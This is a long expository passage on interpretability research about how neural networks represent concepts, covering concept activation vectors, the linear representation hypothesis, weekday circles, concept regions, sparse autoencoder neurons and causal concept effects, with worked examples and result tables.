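Kim and colleagues train a linear probe to separate a network's activations for striped photographs from those for random ones, then take the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary. The boundary is the set of activations *z* where *w · z + b* = 0, and the probe's weight vector *w* is perpendicular to it. For any two points *p* and *q* on the boundary, subtracting *w · q + b* = 0 from *w · p + b* = 0 gives *w · (p − q)* = 0, so *w* is at right angles to every line within the boundary. Dividing *w* by its length gives the concept activation vector, *v* = *w*/|*w*|.

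Suppose a layer has two units, and the striped photographs have activations (2, 3) and (3, 2) while the others have (1, 1) and (2, 0). A probe with *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −10 gives 8 and 7 for the striped photographs and −3 and −4 for the others. The length of *w* is 5, so *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

To find out whether stripes affect the zebra score, Kim and colleagues measure how the score changes when the activation moves a tiny distance along *v*. If *h* is the part of the network that turns the activation at layer *l* into the score for class *k*, the sensitivity for a photograph *x* is

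*S*(*x*) = lim_{ε→0} [*h*(*f_l*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f_l*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f_l*(*x*)) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*h* lists how strongly the class score responds to each unit. The result for the whole class is the share of its photographs with a positive sensitivity:

class score = |{*x* in class *k* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |{*x* in class *k*}|.

With *v* = (0.6, 0.8), four zebra photographs might give these values:

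| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the class score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the first sensitivity were 200. If only a weighted sum follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

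Even two random sets of photographs produce a vector, though a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, with new random counterexamples each time, and use a two-sided *t*-test to check whether the average class score differs from 0.5. Ten runs with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give *t* = 0.25 / (0.1/√10) ≈ 7.9, far above the roughly 2.7 needed at a significance threshold of 0.025. If the standard deviation were 0.4, *t* would be about 2.0 and the concept would fail. But with 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of only 0.52 gives *t* ≈ 4.5 and passes. The test therefore shows whether an effect is repeatable but doesn't measure how large it is.

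### Layers, overlaps and positions

A vector can pass this test and still mislead, and Nicolson and colleagues examined how.

A concept activation vector belongs to one layer, while people usually want to know about the whole network. Let *t* be the part of the network that maps activations at one layer to those at a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ at these layers consistent if *t*(*z* + *v*₁) = *t*(*z*) + *v*₂ for every input. They prove that this is possible only if *t* is a linear function plus a part that repeats with period *v*₁, which a trained network is very unlikely to be. For example, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero doesn't meet this condition, because adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves it at zero.

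That definition is so strict that failing it isn't very alarming. The class scores are more worrying because they can change between layers. On Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" appeared to influence a class positively at one layer and negatively at the next, though the probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a photograph classifier, "striped" raised the scores for tiger and leopard at the penultimate layer but not at earlier layers.

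To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between them as |2(*p* − 0.5)|, where *p* is the share of layers whose class score is above the average for random vectors. The score is 0.5 when three of four layers agree. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the photograph classifier, so layers mostly agreed. However, 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower, so testing a single layer has a fair chance of giving a result that another layer would contradict.

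The vectors for different concepts can also overlap. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on shapes in every combination of colour and texture, and another on data where triangles were the only red shapes. In the second network, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in more similar directions, and "red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles". The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably didn't rely on redness. The score for "red" presumably reflected some of the influence of "triangle". Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green".

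The third problem is that a concept activation vector can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. In an image network, a layer's activation is a grid, with a list of numbers for each position in the picture. Rearranging the vector into the same grid and measuring its length at each position shows how much each part of the picture contributes to it. Nicolson and colleagues also used this dependence as a test by training separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vectors correctly scored highly, while the right-hand ones often did no better than random vectors, which is also correct for that class. A single "striped" vector would have hidden this difference.

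They recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting the vector's length at each position. They tried this advice on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random counterexamples, vectors for medical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept. Vectors for incidental things, such as a ruler in the photograph, reached 80–90%. Anyone who used the medical vectors to explain a diagnosis would be relying on detectors that are wrong at least a quarter of the time.

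### King, queen, roi, reine

Probing starts from examples of a concept and assumes that a matching direction exists. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the best-known formal version in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as any factor that can change in isolation, and specify it by counterfactual pairs of words that differ only in that factor. For male⇒female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". The arrow shows the order of each pair, which determines the sign of the direction.

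Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be changed to French and to Russian at once.

A language model turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector *e*(*x*). It also has a vector *u*(*y*) for each possible next word *y*, and its probabilities follow

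P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*e*(*x*) · *u*(*y*)).

A direction *d* represents male⇒female among the word vectors if, for every male–female word pair, the female word's vector minus the male word's is a positive multiple of *d*. For example, *u*("queen") − *u*("king") = α*d*, where the positive number α can differ between pairs. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then *e*(*x*) · *u*("queen") − *e*(*x*) · *u*("king") = α *e*(*x*) · *d*, so *d* gives a linear readout.

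Changing the concept may require a different vector. Suppose the word vectors differ by (1, 0) from "king" to "queen" and by (1, 1) from "king" to "roi". Adding (1, 0) to *e*(*x*) raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" against "king" by 1, so the text becomes more female and more French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that a vector of this second kind changes the target concept without affecting the concepts that are causally separable from it.

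They link the two kinds of vector by replacing the ordinary dot product with *a*ᵀ Cov(*u*)⁻¹ *b*, where Cov(*u*) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Under their assumptions, this makes causally separable concepts perpendicular and converts the reading direction into the steering direction. They need a new product because training doesn't determine the angles between concepts. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing every *u* with *Au* and every *e* with (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*e* leaves all the probabilities the same but can change those angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

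As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out, relying on word pairs limits the theory to two-valued concepts that single tokens (words or pieces of words) can express, and "truthfulness" has no such pair. One pair can also fit several concepts, since "king" and "queen" differ in sex but are also different chess pieces. Averaging over many pairs helps with this. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the usual estimate, which adds up the differences between the two words' vectors in each pair and divides the sum by its length.

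A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It represents categories as polytopes, shapes with flat sides and corners, and tests the idea on more than 900 concepts. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that the same perpendicular directions and polytopes appear almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. This objection is serious because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so two concepts being nearly perpendicular is very weak evidence that the model treats them as separable.

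### Reading, changing and storing

People use the linear representation hypothesis to support three claims:

- Reading: a linear probe can tell from the activation whether the concept is present.
- Changing: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.
- Storing: all counterfactual pairs differ by multiples of one vector.

A probe can detect a concept in a model's activations even if the model doesn't store that concept as one fixed direction. Suppose adding stripes to a horse moves its activation from (0, 0) to (1, 3), and adding stripes to a shirt moves it from (0, 3) to (1, 0). The first number is 1 for both striped things and 0 for both plain ones, so a probe can use it to detect stripes perfectly. But the differences, (1, 3) and (1, −3), point in quite different directions. Adding their average, (1, 0), to the plain horse gives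 (1, 0), which is the activation of a striped shirt. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image networks, and counts a concept as directional only if one fixed vector works for every counterfactual pair.

Being able to read a quantity from a direction doesn't imply that changing the activation along that direction will have the intended effect on the output. The best evidence is *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), which compares three ways of finding a direction for the same quantity. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that predict the quantity best. Ridge regression does the same but penalises large weights. Distributed Alignment Search instead picks the direction along which replacing the activation's component has the intended effect on the output.

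If *n* is the number of examples and λ the size of the ridge penalty, the weight on each principal direction of the activations is

weight = covariance with the quantity / (variance + λ/*n*),

and ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and covariance 5, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0005. Ordinary least squares gives them weights of 0.05 and 5, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary dominates the probe. With λ/*n* = 1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.0005.

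They tried this on a toy network that predicts sequences produced by a process with three hidden states, using the correct probability of each state as the quantity. They also tried it on Llama-2-7B, a language model, using the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. For Llama, they took the activation for one person's name, replaced its component along the direction with the component from another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's birth decade.

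| Network | Method | Error in reading the quantity | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | Ordinary least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Toy network | Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Toy network | Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Distributed Alignment Search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

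In Llama, intervening on the direction that read birth years best had no effect, since the error was 13.7 with or without the intervention. Part of that direction's good reading score must be due to overfitting, because the probe had 4,096 weights, 8,000 examples and no held-out test. Overfitting can't explain the toy network's results, because its data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Ridge regression also had an advantage, because Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty using the intervention results. An error of 6.4 is still about 2.5 decades, so even the best single direction moved the prediction only part of the way.

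Successfully steering a model by changing a subspace does not prove that the subspace stores the intended concept. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes earlier work in which such a change altered a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the intended concept.

### When one direction is too few

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) defines a concept as a subspace. It groups similar activations into clusters and describes each cluster by the directions in which its members vary most.

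*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022), a predecessor of *MCD*, compared subspaces with single directions from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation. For basketball pictures, the single directions didn't pick out the ball, and in another case they split "nose" into two concepts. This is suggestive, but another method of finding directions might have found one for the ball.

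The directions of greatest variation may also be ones that the network ignores. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for subspaces that matter to the prediction. If *a* is the activation and *c* lists how strongly the network responds to each unit, the relevance of the subspace with axes *U_k* is

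*R_k* = (*U_k*ᵀ*a*) · (*U_k*ᵀ*c*).

For *a* = (10, 1) and *c* = (0.01, 2), the first axis has a relevance of 0.1 and the second a relevance of 2, although the first activation is ten times larger. If perpendicular subspaces together fill the space, their relevances add up to the total relevance, here 2.1. When Chormai and colleagues divided a network's "basketball" score among four subspaces, the heat maps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

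The method describes what the network responds to, but the network doesn't determine how its activations are divided into subspaces. Rotating an activation onto new perpendicular axes and back leaves it unchanged, so the network's output is the same whichever axes the researchers use. They get these four subspaces because they chose to look for four and chose which measure of relevance to maximise.

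### Weekdays on a circle

A concept can have several dimensions only because it combines simpler concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this. A representation is reducible if rotating and shifting it splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, while a separate axis for each breed of dog gives parts that are never active together. Any other representation is irreducible, such as a circle, because each coordinate restricts the other without fixing it.

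Researchers have found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. If day α has the position (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), each step from one day to the next is turned about 51° from the previous step, so no single vector means "one day later". Each day is still easy to read because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the others.

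To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the problems, another case where a model has a representation but doesn't use it as one might expect. In the other two models, the researchers moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day scored 2.58 higher on average than the original answer, or odds of about 13 to 1. When the researchers tried positions inside and outside the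 circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

This contradicts the version of the linear representation hypothesis that says every concept is a single direction, but not every version. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites a clarification by interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn that linearity is about adding and scaling, not the number of dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept this clarification and say their circles are linear in that sense because each lies in a plane.

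Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" lies a little towards Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that it behaves more like seven separate states. They found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

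Gupta and colleagues then moved activations along the circle. Moving them halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time outside that plane. For sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed close to one day's angle and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than to an angle between the two days. When they steered at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day's position on the circle and quickly between those positions.

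Weekdays may be the concept most likely to look discrete, because a weekday word has only seven possible values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. For weekdays at least, a smooth curve drawn through seven points is no evidence that the points in between have a meaning in the model.

### How far linearity holds

There are now hundreds of papers on the hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new ones in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The results they collect include these:

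| Form of the representation | Concept | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Whether a film review is positive | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
| One direction | Gender, plurals, translation | LLaMA-2 7B |
| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit sums | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA-3 8B |
| Concentric layers | Position in a sequence | A recurrent network |
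| No linear relation found | From a company to its chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

Frequency in the training text likely explains the company result. Linear relations appeared for pairs that the text often mentions together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs. It is still unclear whether frequency is the cause or whether it explains other cases.

Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that the theory and the experiments are mostly about different parts of the network. The proofs by Park and colleagues apply only to the final layer, where the model compares its activation with the word vectors, but probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and the proofs don't justify a probe at, for example, layer 15 of 28.

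They also object that the usual form of the hypothesis can't be falsified. "All concepts are directions" is false if the circles count against it, but no number of counterexamples could refute "some concepts are directions". They propose that each claim name the model, layer, concept and data. A concept is then linearly represented if some linear readout keeps the average error on that data below a stated tolerance. Claims that the model uses the representation also need evidence from an intervention.

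How well a linear probe detects a concept can depend on exactly how the concept is defined. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. When probes instead classified the same pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Someone who had tried only "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network doesn't represent the board linearly.

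## Concepts as regions and curved surfaces

On the region view, a concept is a region of activation space, and an input has the concept if its activation falls inside it. A linear probe also defines a region, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region view doesn't require the boundary to be flat, so a concept's region can bend or consist of several separate pieces. But then no single vector points towards the concept, so researchers have no single vector to add to every activation and no fixed direction along which to measure sensitivity.

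*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras to show why a flat boundary might not be enough to separate examples of a concept from other examples. The last step of such a network is usually a weighted sum, so the layer before it has to arrange the four classes so that flat boundaries can separate them. It doesn't have to do the same for "striped", which isn't one of the classes. Suppose the layer has two units, and its output *z* is (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. For any weights *w* and offset *b*, the values of *w · z + b* for tigers and zebras add up to 2*b*, and so do the values for lions and cows, so they can't be positive for both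 striped animals and negative for both plain ones.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a weaker requirement, which they call concept smoothness. Activation space must divide into a region where examples of the concept heavily outnumber counterexamples and another where the opposite holds. Two activations close together in a densely populated area must also fall in the same region.

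To measure closeness they use a kernel κ, a function that is large for nearby activations and small for distant ones. With *N* examples *p_i* and *N* counterexamples *n_i*, the concept density at an activation *z* is

ρ(*z*) = (1/*N*) Σ κ(*z*, *p_i*) − (1/*N*) Σ κ(*z*, *n_i*).

This is close to the summed similarity of exemplar theory, with the counterexamples subtracted. With κ = exp(−distance²) and one stored activation for each of the four animals, a new animal at (1, 0.5) has a density of about 0.33 for "striped", nearly all of it from the tiger. The centre of the square, (0, 0), has a density of exactly 0 because it is equally far from all four. A point far from all four, such as (10, 10), also has a density of almost 0, so a density near 0 can mean either conflicting evidence or no evidence.

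Computing the density requires comparing an activation with every example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore train a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples that define the boundary. The activations it classifies as positive form the concept activation region. Their score for a concept's importance to a class is the share of that class's inputs whose activations lie in the region.

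On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, regions were substantially more accurate than concept activation vectors at detecting concepts in new inputs, especially in the last layers. A second test measured how well each method's class scores correlated with the share of the class that actually has the concept.

| Data | Correlation for regions | Correlation for vectors |
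|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours regions. Their score estimates the share of a class that has the concept, so it will match the true share whenever the classifier is accurate. The vector score instead estimates whether a small step towards the concept raises the class score. If a network detected black wings but did not use them to name species, American crows should score highly on the first measure and not on the second. The table therefore shows that the regions are accurate detectors, but not that they explain predictions better than vectors. Some vector scores do look like plain mistakes, such as the one linking American crows with yellow wings.

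Crabbé and van der Schaar also studied a network trained on the records of 171,942 men to predict death from prostate cancer. Classifiers on its penultimate layer detected each of the five clinical grades of the disease with 90–100% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the network had discovered the grades by itself. But these classifiers used a linear kernel, so flat boundaries were enough to separate the grades. The grade also follows from two scores among the inputs, so detecting it in a later layer is weak evidence of a discovery.

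### One word, several clusters

A concept activation region still depends on a boundary that separates a concept's activations from the rest. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, argue that this separation often fails in image networks. They compute a separate vector for each picture. For a picture containing a car, for example, they find a weight for each channel so that the weighted sum of the channels' grids reproduces the car's outline as closely as possible. Those weights are the local embedding of "car" for that picture. They then cluster the embeddings from many pictures.

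In several networks, "car" split into near, mid-distance and distant cars. A single vector trained on all the pictures hides such groups, and Mikriukov and colleagues found that 50 to 100 pictures are enough to average out the smaller groups. Concepts also overlapped. In DETR, a network that locates objects in pictures, some clusters mixed cars with buses and trucks, or bicycles with motorcycles. Mikriukov and colleagues measure this mixing by a cluster's purity, the share of its embeddings that belong to its most common concept. A cluster of six cars, three trucks and one bus has a purity of 0.6.

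The clusters need not correspond to kinds of car, because each embedding captures what distinguishes the car from the rest of one picture. The same car could have different embeddings on a motorway and in a snowy field. Mikriukov and colleagues also chose by hand where to divide the distance clusters, and they suspect some of the overlap comes from annotators who labelled one vehicle as both a car and a truck. Even so, the split between near and distant cars is a good reason not to trust a "car" detector on distant cars just because its average accuracy is high.

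### Concepts and neurons as sets

If a concept can be a region, we can ask which regions a network's components can mark out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) answer this for sparse autoencoders in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each of its neurons corresponds to one item, and most are inactive for any given input.

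Zhang and colleagues identify a concept with its extension, so a neuron's concept is the set of inputs that activate it. A neuron that responds to tigers and cars thus has a perfectly good concept, for which people happen to have no word. Learning a human concept *C* means bringing the two kinds of set into line. Where several neurons work together, their set contains only the inputs that activate all of them. There are three degrees of success:

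- Detection: every input in *C* activates all the chosen neurons. A neuron that is active for everything detects every concept.
- Separation: in addition, every input in the data that lies outside *C* leaves at least one of the neurons inactive.
- Approximation: the neurons' region matches *C* across the whole activation space, including places where there are no data, up to an error of ε.

In the standard design, a neuron is active when *w · x* + *b* > 0, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Several neurons together mark out the overlap of such regions, which is always convex. Whether they can separate a concept therefore depends on its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a finite dataset, Zhang and colleagues' conditions are:

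- One neuron can separate *C* if and only if the convex hull of *C* does not touch the convex hull of the other inputs.
- Several neurons can separate *C* if and only if the convex hull of *C* contains none of the other inputs.

The second condition is necessary because a convex region that includes all of *C* must include its hull, and so any outsider within the hull. It is sufficient because each outsider beyond the hull can have a neuron of its own whose boundary cuts it off. The four animals and the gauge readings from the discussion of exemplar theory give every possible result:

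| Concept | Other inputs | One neuron | Several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | Zebras, lions, cows | Yes | Yes |
| Striped animals | Lions, cows | No | Yes |
| Normal readings (5 and 6) | 0 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Abnormal readings (0 and 10) | 5 and 6 | No | No |

Two neurons could together identify "striped", one active when *z*₁ − *z*₂ < 1 and the other when *z*₁ − *z*₂ > −1. Tigers and zebras activate both because their difference is 0, while lions, at 2, and cows, at −2, each activate only one. No number of neurons can identify the abnormal readings this way, because the normal readings lie between them.

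These theorems concern which neurons could exist, but training may not find them. Approximation can also require very many neurons. For a smoothly rounded convex region in *r* dimensions, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to *m*^(−2/(*r* − 1)), where *m* is the number of neurons. In 11 dimensions, halving this error takes 32 times as many neurons.

Zhang and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on activations for ten classes of photograph and for sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. They ranked the neurons by how well each matched a concept, took the overlap of the best few, and scored it by F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with both missed examples and false alarms. For tench, a fish, the best single neuron scored 0.446 and five together scored 0.768. For one-star reviews, using three neurons raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Both were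 among the easier concepts. Adding a neuron can only shrink the overlap, so it removes false alarms but eventually loses genuine examples too.

With the standard design, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several neurons. The Top-K design lets only the *k* highest-scoring neurons be active at once, so a neuron's region depends on the other neurons' scores and need not be convex. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K neuron. A single well-matched neuron can therefore have a complicated region that can't be determined from its weights alone.

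### Whether class regions are convex

Overlaps of flat-sided regions are convex, so it matters whether the regions that networks actually form are convex too. Gärdenfors holds that natural properties are convex regions for people. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured the convexity of regions in networks for images, speech, text, body movement and blood cells. Each region was one of the network's own classes, meaning all the inputs that the network assigns to one label.

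The first measure takes two activations from the same class and picks ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. It feeds each point through the remaining layers and records the share of points that the network still assigns to the class. The second measure is for curved regions, such as a crescent, where a straight line between two members may leave the region. It links every activation to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest route between two members along these links, and records the share of activations along the way that belong to the class.

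Both scores were well above what random labels would give, which for the second measure is about 1 divided by the number of classes. Training a network further on the labels generally raised them. In the movement network, for example, straight-line convexity rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last. That 100% is a mathematical necessity, because if the final step is a weighted sum, a class with the highest score at two points also has the highest score everywhere between them. Scoring above random labels is also easy, since any layer that puts similar inputs near each other would do so.

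The final step does constrain what earlier layers must do. Ren and Lim (2026) consider two classes shaped like interlocked rings in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*. No flat boundary can separate the rings, so a network with a linear final layer has to unlink them before that layer. A class can therefore be convex in the last layer but tangled with another in an earlier one.

Tětková and colleagues also asked whether classes that were already convex before the extra training were easier to learn. The correlation between a class's convexity and the share of its members that the network later recognised was 0.22 for the neighbour measure and 0.24 for the straight-line measure. Convexity therefore accounts for only 5–6% of the variation between classes, although they call the association strong. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a news article from the researchers' university,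 Jensen (2025) presents convexity as a possible predictor of how well a model will learn a task, which is optimistic given such small correlations. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity was correlated with agreement between image networks and people's behaviour. None of these findings directly concerns concepts such as "striped", which the networks never had to predict.

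### Curved surfaces

A region represents whether an input has a concept, but many concepts take a range of values, such as temperature, which runs from cold to hot, and colour, which varies in hue and lightness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats such a concept as a manifold, roughly a smooth curve or curved surface with few dimensions inside the much higher-dimensional activation space. The input's position on the manifold gives the concept's value. In this account, an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. A concept with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

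In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found smooth curves or surfaces for ages, temperatures, days and colours. They call these "manifolds", but say the word is partly convention and "partly hope". The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When they moved activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is better evidence than the shape alone, though Gupta and colleagues found that the same model's weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. Temperature and colour are more convincing cases, because their intermediate values have meanings.

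A sparse autoencoder could represent a manifold in two ways. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). Two dictionary items, one along each axis, can rebuild every day. Both are active for all seven days, so neither stands for a particular day. Bhalla and colleagues call this "capture". Alternatively, seven items could each be active near one day and together cover the circle like tiles.

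To find out which happens, they built artificial data from known manifolds in 128 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 512 dictionary items. Capture worked best when about four items were active at a time. With fewer, the manifolds broke up across unrelated groups of items. With many more, redundant items were active for each point and were no longer specific to anything. In practice, they found that autoencoders used an untidy mixture of capture and tiling.

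If they are right, someone who inspects dictionary items one at a time may never notice the manifold, and adding a single item to an activation may push the activation off the manifold. They therefore search for groups of items that are active together either more or less often than chance would predict. Looking for items that are rarely active together matters because items for opposite sides of a circle are rarely active for the same input. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds.

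### Drawing a region around anything

One objection to the region view is that a flexible enough region can surround any set. Suppose someone labels 200 photographs "blick" or "not blick" by tossing a coin. If the kernel is so narrow that any two photographs have almost zero similarity, each "blick" photograph has its own small region, and the classifier sorts all 200 correctly. Directions have a similar problem in layers with more units than examples, where a linear probe can usually fit random labels too. Using a layer with few units prevents this for directions, but a narrow kernel can still fit random labels there.

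Crabbé and van der Schaar guard against it by testing each classifier on new inputs and comparing it with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. "Blick" would fail, because labels assigned by coin toss don't help predict the label of a new photograph. But "zebra or fire engine" would pass easily, because its region consists of two tidy clusters, and new zebras and fire engines will fall inside them. The tiger-and-zebra region for "striped" has the same form, so we can't tell from its shape whether the network has grouped the animals by their stripes or the researcher has merely listed two classes.

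This affects the results for digits and birds, because Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that go with particular classes, such as the loop found in every 8. A flexible classifier could recognise the cluster of 8s and learn to label them "loop" even if the network does not represent loops. Testing on new 8s would not reveal this. A better test would leave out whole classes, for example by fitting the region to tigers and zebras and then testing it on striped shirts. If the shirts fall outside, the region identifies those animals rather than stripes.

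Zhang and colleagues show in one example how much the choice of test inputs matters. They searched sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B for neurons that pick out words and word fragments beginning with a given letter. The neuron they selected for "b" was also active for strings such as "getBean" and "listBox". A rule meant to describe the neuron's set scored 0.93 on held-out examples, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was 0.55. The neuron's actual concept was closer to "has a *b* near the start".

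## Concepts as causal variables

We can know that a network's activations for tigers and zebras lie in one region without knowing whether this affects the network's output. On the causal view, a concept is a variable *C* that someone can set to a chosen value to see what changes. Setting *C* to 1 is an intervention, usually written do(*C* = 1) to distinguish it from finding that *C* is 1.

The variable can describe either the world that produced the input or the network's computation. In the first case, "striped" describes the animal in front of the camera, and setting it to 0 means producing a picture of the same animal without stripes. In the second, "striped" is something the network computes on the way to its answer, and setting it means changing an activation while the network runs. The two variables may have different values for the same picture. For example, if slatted shadows also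 activate the network's variable, it will be 1 for some animals without stripes.

### Changing what is in the picture

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, consider photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A network's "bicycle" score will tend to be higher for pictures with cars, even if the network doesn't use the cars. To find out whether it uses them, someone has to edit out the cars and see whether the score changes.

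Their definition treats a picture as the result of a process. Concepts *C*₀, …, *C_k* and incidental factors ε produce an image *I* = *g*(*C*₀, …, *C_k*, ε), and the network turns the image into a score *f*(*I*). The causal concept effect of *C*₀ is

E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C*₀ = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C*₀ = 0)],

which is the average score when the concept is set to present minus the average when it is set to absent, with the other concepts left as they were.

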